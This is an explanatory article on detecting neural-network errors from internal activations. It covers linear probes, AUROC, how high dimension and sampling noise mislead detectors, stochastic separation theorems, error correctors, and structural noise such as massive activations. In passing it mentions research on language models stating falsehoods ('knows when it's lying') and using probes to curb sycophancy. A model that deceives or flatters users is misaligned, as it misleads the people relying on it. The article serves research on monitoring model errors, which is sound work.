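# High-dimensional activations and error detection: how dimension and structural noise hide failures, and how to reduce them

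## What it means to detect errors from activations

Activation-based error detection methods use a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, to predict whether it has made a mistake. A language model can state a wrong date as fluently as a right one, so the text alone gives little sign of an error, and the activations often give more. An error detector is a function that takes activations and returns a score, which is higher when a failure is more likely. Developers fit the detector on past outputs already labeled correct or incorrect, then run it beside the model on new ones.

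Detecting errors from activations requires access to the network's internals, so it works for people who build models or download their weights but not for customers who see only text. It is also difficult because there may be only tens of known failures to learn from. A modern network produces thousands of activations for every word, and only a few directions among them bear on correctness.

### Activations and the residual stream

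A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, or activation, and the length of the list, d, is the layer's width. Each activation is therefore a point in d-dimensional space, and ten thousand inputs produce a cloud of ten thousand points.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector. Each block then reads from the stream and adds to it, first through an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a multilayer perceptron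 (MLP), which processes each token separately.

Because the blocks only add to the stream, whatever an early block writes stays there until a later one cancels it. The individual axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read and write it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single number in the stream to track mistakes, so a detector has to look for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of all d numbers.

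Activation vectors have grown longer in newer, larger language models. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, give a width, or number of values per vector, of 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 1,600 for the largest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives widths for Meta's Llama 3 family of 4,096 at 8 billion parameters, 8,192 at 70 billion and 16,384 at 405 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, so one vector per layer makes 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token that a detector could use.

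### How the practice arose, and its uses

The practice of fitting small classifiers to hidden layers comes from work on image networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer of fixed image-classification networks to predict the image's class. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers. They also warned that a probe given too many features may overfit, which would make its results meaningless.

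Those probes predicted what was in the picture. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) used a similar linear classifier to tell correctly classified images from misclassified, corrupted, adversarial or completely unfamiliar ones. The classifier's inputs were the activations in an image network's last hidden layer and the network's sorted output probabilities.

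Later work studied language models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed true and false statements to two models of about 7 billion parameters and trained a small network to distinguish them from the activations. They always tested the network on a topic absent from its training, such as cities or chemical elements. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, while prompting a model to judge the statements itself reached at most 56%. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) examined how Llama 2 models represent simple true and false statements. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that the models wrote freely, rather than ready-made statements, across ten datasets. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the activations at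 the end of the question, before the model began its answer, to predict whether that answer would be correct.

Azaria and Mitchell proposed the obvious use, which is to mark a doubtful statement for the user, or delete it and have the model try again. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, mostly those where the model had no steady preference for the right answer, though they present this as a diagnostic and not a remedy. A probe that works before the model answers could send a hard question elsewhere and avoid a bad reply, and a robot's detector could stop the arm mid-task. *LPASS* (2025) lists other uses for probes, including studying how models represent code and curbing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

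### What counts as a failure, and who decides

A detector learns to predict whatever is labeled a failure in its training data. When a language model answers questions, a failure is an answer that disagrees with the reference answer. Orgad and colleagues include all types of error, from false facts to bad arithmetic, but exclude refusals. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, and its whole run is labeled as a success or failure. The run fails if it ends without reaching the goal, for example because the program still crashes or the agent has booked the wrong flight. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. It fails an episode, which is one attempt at a task, if time runs out before it completes the task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. An image classifier fails when the class it predicts differs from the true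 one.

All four kinds of label can be wrong. Orgad and colleagues mostly graded a free-form answer as correct if the reference string appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases, but it rejected correct answers on one dataset, so they used a second language model to grade that one. A lucky guess can also be labeled correct when the model didn't know the answer, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions.

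Ready-made statements have cleaner labels. Azaria and Mitchell produced most of their false statements by taking a value from another row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For general science, they had ChatGPT write facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 that at least one of two human annotators questioned. But these labels describe sentences the model reads, while a detector in use must judge sentences the model writes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) also used supplied answers, and its probes separated true from false almost perfectly on one benchmark, HaluEval. A language model wrote that benchmark's false answers, however, so a probe may be responding to the style of a made-up answer as much as its falsity.

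For agents and robots, the label applies to the whole run, but activations are recorded at each step, and the first fifty steps of a failed run may have been faultless. Automatic checks also cover only what their author thought to test, and a run that would have succeeded is labelled a failure if it exceeds the time limit. For images, the main problem is that the dataset's labels may be wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Gorbett and Blanchard used got only 475 of 10,000 test images wrong. If one label in 200 were mistaken, around 50 of those 475 recorded failures could be cases where the classifier was right. Label errors may account for a larger share of recorded failures as models improve.

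### Turning an activation into a score

The most common probe is logistic regression. Write x for an activation, and let y = 1 stand for a failure and y = 0 for a success. The probe has one weight per dimension, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes

z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where w·x means "multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results". The value p lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability of failure. The points where z = 0 form a flat boundary: a line if there are two dimensions, a hyperplane if there are more. Fitting the probe to n labelled examples means finding the w and b that minimise

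−(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ) + α‖w‖²

The first part of the loss penalizes confident mistakes. A real failure that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gets p = 0.01 adds about 4.6. The second part is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant α that the developer picks. Without it, a probe that separates its training examples perfectly has no best weights, because scaling them all up always lowers the first part further. Orgad and colleagues used this kind of probe with the default settings of a standard software library.

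Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method. They averaged the activations of successes and failures separately, then used the difference between the two averages, called the class shift, as the direction to score along.

A detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of failures that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and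 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, but the number of false alarms an operator sees for each real one does. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a detector that catches 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10% raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. This is a reason to also report the false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, as Gorbett and Blanchard do at 95% detection for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

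More elaborate probes seem to add little. Azaria and Mitchell trained a network with three hidden layers and, judging by the layer sizes, more than a million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same activations. Aiersilan compared a linear probe with a small neural network on three models and four datasets, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

### Choosing the layer and the token

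In image classifiers, probes generally work better on later layers. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified 94% of images after the first block they probed and 31% after the last, with the error falling at almost every block in between. This is expected, because training pushes the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. A language model's last layer is instead trained to predict the next token, and truthfulness is usually easier to read from somewhat earlier layers. Of the five layers that Azaria and Mitchell tried in one 32-layer model, the 20th did best, with 71% accuracy compared with 64% for the last. Aiersilan found that probes performed best at blocks 13 to 18 of 32 in two models and at blocks 19 to 25 of 28 in a third, excluding an artificial benchmark on which many blocks were near perfect.

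Testing every layer and reporting only the best one overstates how well errors can be detected. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 10,000 questions used only to choose the layer.

The choice of which token to probe can matter more than the choice of layer. Orgad and colleagues compared token positions in Mistral-7b-instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On trivia questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last generated token, 0.76 at the end of the question, and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself (such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut). On arithmetic, the figures were 0.74, 0.72 and 0.92. Probing the answer itself requires locating it in the text, which for open-ended questions often took another call to a language model. Probing at the end of the question avoids that step, but gives the same score to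 every answer the model might produce, whether right or wrong.

When no single token stands out, one can average the activations over the whole answer. For agents and robots, one can also score every step and keep the maximum. This preserves the high score of a single bad step, which an average would dilute. But the maximum also tends to rise with the number of steps, so longer runs look more suspicious whether or not they fail.

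### The shape of the cloud

The remaining methods work on the cloud of activations as a whole, and describing them requires a few terms from statistics. If a layer had only two numbers, we could plot each input as a dot on paper. The mean is the centre of the cloud, found by averaging each coordinate. If inputs that score high on the first number tend to score high on the second, the dots might form a long ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. The covariance matrix records this shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two numbers, say 5 and 5, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much the two vary together, say 4.

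An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the amount of stretch is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvectors are the rising diagonal (1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and the falling diagonal (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction, so this cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along its length and 1 across it. The eigenvectors, in order of decreasing variance, are the principal components. In d dimensions the recipe is the same. With m for the mean, the covariance matrix is

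C = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ

and each principal component u satisfies Cu = λu, where λ is its eigenvalue.

If we colour the failures red, they may sit slightly to the lower right of the other dots. The second principal component then separates them from the rest, while the first does not separate them at all, even though it captures more variance. This can happen because the calculation of the components doesn't use the failure labels. The leading components can also separate errors, as they did for true and false answers in Aiersilan's plots for one benchmark.

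In two dimensions, a hundred points are enough to see the ellipse they form. At a width of 4,096, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the labelled sets contain far fewer examples than that.

| Study | Width d | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and Blanchard, CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 475 misclassified images |
| Aiersilan | 3,584 or 4,096 | 400 per benchmark |
| Azaria and Mitchell | 4,096 | 6,084 statements |
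| Orgad and colleagues | 4,096 | about 1,500 to 10,000 per training set |

Sometimes a few examples are enough. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on factual questions with 160 examples, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540. But trivia questions are quick to ask and a program can grade the answers, whereas a robotics team that runs 100 episodes with a policy that succeeds 80% of the time gets only about 20 failures to learn from.

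## How high dimension hides the boundary between success and failure

A probe trained on 4,096-dimensional activations from 20 failures and 80 successes will separate the two groups perfectly, but may be nearly useless on the next run. Engineers often blame this on the "curse of dimensionality". The mathematician Richard Bellman introduced that phrase in 1957 for the difficulty of optimising over many variables, and it has since gained many other meanings (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018, *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*).

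High dimension makes errors harder to detect through three separate effects. A hyperplane can split a small set of points whatever their labels, sampling noise adds up over the dimensions, and distances between points become almost equal. Other mathematical results show that high dimension can also help, and the people who developed them have used them to build error correctors.

### Splitting the training examples perfectly

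Draw three points on paper, not all on one line. There are eight ways to label them as successes and failures, and a straight line can produce all eight. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can produce 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that pair opposite corners. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count. Let n points lie in d dimensions in general position, which means that no three share a line, no four share a plane, and so on. A hyperplane can then produce

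2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ]

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings. If n is at most d + 1, the bracket counts every subset of n − 1 objects, so it equals 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the total is 2ⁿ. Every labelling is possible.

A linear probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers (the weights and the constant b), and requiring a particular score on each of n examples gives n linear equations. If n is at most d + 1 and the equations are independent, a solution always exists. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, describe this geometrically. The points are the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to higher dimensions, and a flat cut can separate any set of corners from the rest.

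At a width of d = 4,096, a hyperplane can fit any labels on 200 examples, even the results of 200 coin tosses. It can produce nearly all labellings until the number of examples approaches 2(d + 1), here 8,194. At that point it can produce exactly half, and the share then falls quickly. By the large-sample approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the share is 98% for 8,000 points and about 1% for 8,400. Azaria and Mitchell's 6,084 statements are well below that range, so their results are informative only because they tested on topics left out of training.

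Pure noise can also produce a wide gap between the groups. Suppose every number in the 200 activations is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and coin tosses decide the labels. Use the difference between the two group averages as the scoring direction. Each activation has a length of about √4,096 = 64 and is nearly at right angles to all the others, so a training example's score comes mostly from its own contribution to its group's average. Along this direction, the training examples lie on average about √(4,096/200) = 4.5 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. A plot would show two clean clusters, but new examples would land on the correct side only half the time.

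Methods that ignore the labels have a related weakness. When data has about as many dimensions as examples, principal component analysis and clustering reliably find patterns in random noise, according to results reviewed in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013).

### How sampling noise accumulates

How well a probe performs on held-out examples depends on how accurately it has located the class shift. We can calculate this with a simple model. Suppose failures follow the normal distribution N(μ, I) and successes follow N(−μ, I), so that each of the d numbers varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. The class shift is then 2μ. Let m be the length of μ, and set m = 1.5.

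If μ were known, a detector could score each activation by projecting it onto the direction of μ. Failures would score m on average and successes −m, both with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at zero would correctly classify a fraction Φ(m) of activations, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For m = 1.5, that fraction is 93%.

A real detector has to estimate μ from n labelled examples, say half of each kind. Flip the sign of every success, so that all n examples centre on μ, and average them. The result is

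û = μ + e

where e is the sampling noise. Each coordinate of e has a variance of 1/n, so the squared length of e is about d/n. In many dimensions e is also nearly perpendicular to μ, as a random vector is to any fixed one. The estimate û therefore has a squared length of about m² + d/n, while its overlap with the truth, μ·û, stays near m². Along the estimated direction a new failure scores, on average,

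μ·û / ‖û‖ ≈ m² / √(m² + d/n)

again with a spread of 1, which gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( m² / √(m² + d/n) ).

With 200 examples, the typical error in any one coordinate is 0.07. But the squared errors add up to 20.5 across 4,096 coordinates, compared with 2.25 for the signal. The estimated direction is therefore about 72 degrees away from the true one, and accuracy falls to 68%.

| Direction estimated from 200 examples in | Accuracy on new examples | AUROC |
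|---|---|---|
| all 4,096 dimensions | 68% | 0.75 |
| 20 dimensions that hold the whole class shift | 93% | 0.98 |
| 20 dimensions chosen at random | 51% | 0.52 |

Dropping dimensions therefore helps only if the ones that remain hold the signal. Twenty dimensions picked at random keep on average 20/4,096 of the shift's squared length, which cuts m from 1.5 to about 0.10. Even a detector that used the exact direction of the shift within those 20 dimensions would be right only 54% of the time.

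These failures would not show up in the training data. The 200 training examples lie on average 4.8 standard deviations on the correct side of the full-width boundary, while new examples average only 0.47. More data helps, but reaching 90% accuracy at full width takes about 4,900 examples. A cleverer rule wouldn't help in this model because the noise is equal in all directions, so the averaged difference is already the best guess without knowing the direction of the shift. Doing better without more data requires outside knowledge, either about where the signal lies or, when the noise is uneven or correlated, about the shape of the noise.

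Fan and Fan (2008) proved the general result in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. Their motivating example was tumour classification, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. They analysed a rule that estimates the two class means and ignores correlations between features. With equal class sizes and independent noise, their bound on the rule's error reduces to the formula above. As d grows, the squared distance between the class means must grow at least in proportion to √(d/n) for the rule to stay more accurate than guessing. If it grows more slowly, the error can tend to one half, even as the classes move so far apart that a rule using the true means would make almost no mistakes.

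A second theorem in the same paper shows that, under mild conditions on the noise, almost every randomly chosen direction classifies no better than guessing. In the example above, the signal along a random direction is about 1.5/64 = 0.02 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 51%.

Fan and Fan conclude that high-dimensional classification needs feature selection: the detector should use only the coordinates that differ most between the classes. This suits gene data, where a few dozen genes may carry most of the difference. It is less clearly suited to a language model's residual stream, where individual axes have no special status and the class shift may be spread thinly over thousands of them. The detector still needs to find a few good directions there.

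The expected AUROC falls further when failures are scarce. With n₁ failures and n₀ successes, the n in the formula becomes 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀). For the robotics team with 20 failures and 80 successes, this comes to 64, and the expected AUROC at full width is 0.65. A million more successes would raise the effective n only to 80 and the AUROC to 0.67. The rarer class limits the effective n, so a team that wants a better estimate of the class shift has to record more failures.

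Having fewer failures than successes also biases the boundary. Suppose the team assigns each new run to the closer estimated class mean. The mean estimated from 20 failures is about 14 units from the true mean, while the one estimated from 80 successes is only about 7 units off. In 4,096 dimensions, these errors add to the distance from almost every new run, so almost every run is closer to the success mean and is labeled a success. If 80% of runs succeed, the rule is about 80% accurate but detects almost no failures. Fan and Fan's bound includes a term for this imbalance. Setting the threshold on held-out runs removes the bias but leaves the AUROC at 0.65.

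### When all distances look the same

A detector can work without estimating a direction. It can store past activations and give each new one the label of its nearest neighbor, or it can raise an alarm when a new activation is far from every recorded success. Both methods rely on distances, which can become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

In the two-class model above, the squared distance between two examples of the same class is a sum of 4,096 independent terms that average 2 each, so the distance is close to √8,192 = 90.5, with a spread of about 1. For two examples from opposite classes, the class shift adds 9 to the squared distance, which increases the distance by 9/(2 × 90.5) = 0.05, a twentieth of the spread. In the 20 dimensions that hold the whole shift, typical distances are around 6.3, still with a spread of about 1, and the shift adds about 0.7.

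A rule that copied the label of the nearest of 200 stored examples would be right only about 54% of the time at full width, against 68% for the averaged direction. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the individual examples, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule relies on a single example with all its noise. Distances to the stored examples also become more similar. With 10,000 stored examples, the nearest would lie about 87 units from a new point and the farthest about 94.

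Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a condition under which this happens in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* Let D be the distance from a new point to a random stored point, and let the relative variance be the variance of D² divided by the square of its mean. If the relative variance tends to zero as the dimension grows, then for any fixed number of stored points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. The theorem also allows other powers of D. In the model above, the relative variance is 2/d, or about 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. The condition can hold even when every dimension correlates with every other, as one of the paper's examples shows. In the paper's experiments, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

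They also describe data for which distances do not lose their contrast. If all the coordinates are copies of one number, the points lie on a diagonal line, and the problem is one-dimensional however many coordinates there are. If the data form tight clusters and the new point falls inside one of them, that cluster remains clearly nearer than the rest. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, so distances keep their contrast whenever the relative variance does not shrink to zero.

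Real activations vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others, so the distances between them are unlikely to concentrate completely. But these distances may still have little to do with errors. If most of the variation comes from structural noise such as topic, the nearest stored example will usually be on the same topic, whether or not the model got it right.

### The case that high dimension helps

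*High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) attributes both the curse and the "blessing" of dimensionality to concentration of measure. In many dimensions, random points lie at nearly equal distances from the centre of the cloud, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. This undermines nearest-neighbour search, but it also lets a hyperplane separate each point from the rest.

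Stochastic separation theorems make this precise. The version in Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, starts from data centred at zero and scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Let Y be any finite set of points in the ball and x a random point. Choose a threshold t between ½ and 1. The point x is separable from Y if

x·y < t (x·x) for every y in Y.

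A hyperplane perpendicular to the line from the centre to x crosses that line a fraction t of the way to x. The point x is separable from Y if all of Y lies on the same side of this hyperplane as the centre.

The theorem requires that the probability density of x never exceed K/rᵈ times the density of a uniform distribution over the ball, where K is a constant and r lies between 1/(2t) and 1. Under this condition, if Y contains fewer than δ(2rt)ᵈ/K points, x is separable from all of them with probability greater than 1 − δ.

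The proof is short. For a given y, the positions of x that fail the test form a ball of radius at most 1/(2t). With t = 0.8, this ball fills at most 0.9% of the unit ball in 10 dimensions and about 4 × 10⁻²¹ of it in 100 dimensions. The density assumption limits the probability that x falls in so small a region, and summing this bound over all the points in Y gives the result.

With r = 0.75, K = 1 and a required probability of 99%, the guarantee covers no points in 10 dimensions, 91 in 50, 828,180 in 100 and 6.8 × 10¹³ in 200. The set Y need not be random, so it could contain every success a company has logged.

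These are worst-case figures, and well-behaved data can be separated in fewer dimensions. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and counted how many a flat cut of this kind could separate from all the others. The typical share was 16% in 10 dimensions, 77% in 20 and 98% in 30.

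### The error corrector and its test on pedestrians

The practical proposal is a corrector, a small classifier that attaches to a finished AI system and intercepts its known mistakes. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues say it should be simple, preserve the system's existing skills, learn in one step without repeated optimisation, and accept new corrections without undoing old ones. Retraining a large network does not reliably meet any of these conditions.

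To build a corrector, an engineer records the system's internal activations and labels those that accompanied errors. The engineer subtracts the mean, discards principal components with very little variance, and rescales the remaining ones so that each has a variance of 1, a step known as whitening. A formula going back to the statistician Ronald Fisher then gives the scoring direction:

w = (C₁ + C₀)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

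where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the errors and the successes, and C₁ and C₀ are their covariance matrices. The engineer sets the threshold at the lowest score among the known errors, so that the corrector catches all of them by construction. The open question is how many correct outputs it catches as well.

Gorban, Burton and colleagues ran their test on a network trained to decide whether an image shows a pedestrian. The training set had 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. The errors were false detections, and the activations came from a layer 4,096 units wide. A crude corrector without whitening removed each chosen false detection but also discarded about 2% of the 114,000 correct detections. With whitening and only the first 50 principal components, the corrector isolated single errors without losing any correct detections.

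A single hyperplane couldn't cleanly remove 25 false detections together with 50 components, but with more than 87 it removed all 25 and kept all 114,000 correct detections.

Results on street video were more mixed. In footage from Nottingham, with 2,896 correct and 189 false detections, a linear classifier fitted by an iterative method removed 13 false detections without losing any correct ones, but removing more meant losing some. On a second video, a corrector removed all 31 false detections and lost one of 490 correct ones. On a third, it removed all nine false detections but lost 118 of 4,288 correct ones, which is a poor result for use in a car, where not missing people matters most.

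### Isolating a known error and recognising a new one

The separation theorem applies equally to a correct detection picked at random, which satisfies the same assumptions as an error and is just as easy to isolate. The theorem therefore shows that a flat cut can memorise individual points. Cover's count already showed nearly the same for small sets, and the theorem extends this to very large sets of successes. An error detector must instead flag failures that have not happened yet.

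In the two-class model with 50 dimensions and successes centred at zero, a corrector can be built from one known failure. That failure lies about 7.7 units from the centre, and successes are unlikely to reach anywhere near as far in its direction. But a new failure shares only the class shift of length 3 with the known one, so it scores about 1.2 in that direction. The corrector would therefore miss practically all new failures, although it would raise almost no false alarms.

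A similar calculation helps interpret the pedestrian result. Suppose the whitened activations were normally distributed in d dimensions, and someone picked 25 correct detections at random and treated them as errors. Along the direction of their average, the 25 would score about √(d/25), with a spread of 1, while the highest of the 114,000 others would score about 4.3. In 2,000 dimensions, the 25 would score around 8.9 and separate easily, so perfect separation with 2,000 components is no evidence that the errors have anything in common. With 87 components, the 25 would score only about 1.9 and would not separate. The false detections did separate at around 87 components, so they probably share a direction, or else lie unusually far from the centre. Running the same procedure on 25 randomly chosen correct detections would have been a useful control.

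Gorban and Tyukin prove a theorem about removing groups of errors with a single cut. If k errors are unrelated, the cut's distance from the centre of the cloud has to shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so it also removes more and more successes. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee need not weaken as k grows. Their procedure therefore sorts the errors into clusters of similar cases first and builds one corrector for each. Correctors sometimes prevent new mistakes too, which Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin attribute to correlation between mistakes. In the Nottingham video, a corrector built with Fisher's formula removed noticeably more false detections than it had learned from, which is some evidence of this. However, neighbouring frames of a video show much the same scene, so some of the extra detections may have been near copies of the ones it had learned from.

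Correlated errors share a direction, so detecting them again requires estimating a class shift from few failures. The separation theorems do not remove the sampling noise in that estimate.

Gorbett and Blanchard nonetheless credit the blessing of dimensionality for their results on image classifiers, citing the separation theorems. Their linear detector, which used 2,058 numbers per image, separated correct CIFAR-10 classifications from all four kinds of faulty input combined, with an AUROC of 0.969. The network's highest output probability alone reached 0.925. For the misclassified images, they had 475 errors and 475 correct cases. That is fewer than half as many examples as dimensions, so a perfect fit to the training set was certain. But their figures come from held-out data, so the detector did find real differences.

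It is less clear whether high dimension produced those differences. On ordinary misclassified images, the failures that matter most here, the detector scored 0.939 on CIFAR-10, against 0.930 for the single probability. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it scored 0.847, below the single probability's 0.860. The large gains came mostly on unfamiliar, corrupted and adversarial images, which may push the activations so far from normal that the shift is easy to detect in any number of dimensions.

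Their most striking comparison used only CIFAR-10 images on which the network was more than 99.999% confident. The detector scored 0.922, while the network's confidence, measured by its output probability, scored 0.513. This shows that activations can reveal errors that confidence does not. But confidence was almost certain to score poorly, because the selected images all had nearly the same confidence. The comparison also doesn't show whether the detector needed many dimensions or a few well-chosen ones, because it used 2,058 numbers and confidence is only one.

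Gorbett and Blanchard also tested whether the detector could recognize a type of error left out of its training. When they left out images altered by the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack, the AUROC for those images dropped from 0.999 to 0.822. When they left out misclassified images, the AUROC for those was 0.863. The detector still worked fairly well, so different types of error must have something in common. But much was also specific to each type. In a separate experiment, a linear classifier perfectly separated misclassified images from corrupted ones.

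### The dimension that counts

All the guarantees in the separation theorem depend on d, which should be the intrinsic dimension of the activations, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary. This is rarely the width of the layer. As Grechuk and colleagues note, data along a straight line are one-dimensional however many numbers describe each point. Such data also break the theorem's density assumption, because all their probability lies in a region with no volume. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues suggest measuring intrinsic dimension by how often one random data point fails to separate from another. The estimate is the dimension in which evenly spread points would fail equally often.

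In the pedestrian network, the variance of the 4,096 activations was spread so unevenly across directions that Fisher's formula could not use their covariance matrix directly. Two standard rules for choosing how many principal components to keep gave 13 and 45. The test also kept 2,000 components and whitened them, which gives the 2,000th as much weight as the first. This makes the data spread across many more dimensions by amplifying variation that may be mostly noise.

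A low intrinsic dimension weakens the separation guarantee but also reduces sampling noise. Suppose activations vary equally in 45 directions, and the class shift from the worked example lies within them. A direction estimated from 200 examples then classifies new examples with 92% accuracy, but the separation theorem covers a set of only 36 successes under the settings used above. With 2,000 directions and the same class shift, the theorem covers more successes than anyone could record, but accuracy falls to 74%.

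## Finding and removing structural noise

Most of the variation in a model's activations is unrelated to errors. A correct 400-token answer can produce very different activations from a correct 40-token answer. "Structural noise" has no standard definition, and papers on activations refer to confounds, nuisance components or anisotropy instead. A workable definition is systematic variation in activations, from sources such as topic, position or length, that does not distinguish successes from failures.

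Unlike sampling noise, structural noise does not shrink with more data. Collecting ten times as many examples cuts the error in an estimated mean by a factor of about three, but the activations for long and short answers still differ by as much as before. Wrong labels are a separate problem because they misstate which outputs failed but don't change the activations.

### Where structural noise comes from

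Activations cluster around a point away from zero. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the average activation of each vocabulary item in two models and the distance from zero to the centre of those averages. In GPT-2, that distance grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. By the last layer, a typical vocabulary item's distance from the centre was only 0.3 times the centre's distance from zero. Two unrelated words would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives a similar result for 169 demographic groups. The mean of the groups' activation vectors was 0.95 times as long as the vectors were on average, a ratio that would be near 0 for random directions.

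A few coordinates can also be far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence qualified. They always lay in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. When Sun and colleagues set these values to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy unchanged. The model depends on these values as constants, but they carry almost no information about the input.

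Newer work confirms that massive activations depend far more on position than on meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary items trigger them when placed first in a sequence. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that a single input coordinate of an early MLP switches these activations on. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894, and moving the largest value of a random input there was enough to produce massive outputs.

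These values can dominate the principal components. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one token with a huge activation makes the matrix of activations nearly one-dimensional. For example, if one token's activation has length 3,000 and 999 others each have length 25, the one token accounts for 94% of the total squared length. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token cut that component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a milder pattern, in which the largest coordinate held 9% of the variance on average and at most 17%. The size of the problem evidently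 depends on the model and on which tokens are recorded.

A detector that averages activations over the whole sequence will include massive values that a detector using a single late token may not. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,557 at the first token adds about 26 to an average over 100 tokens and about 13 to an average over 200, so that coordinate of the average mostly reflects sequence length.

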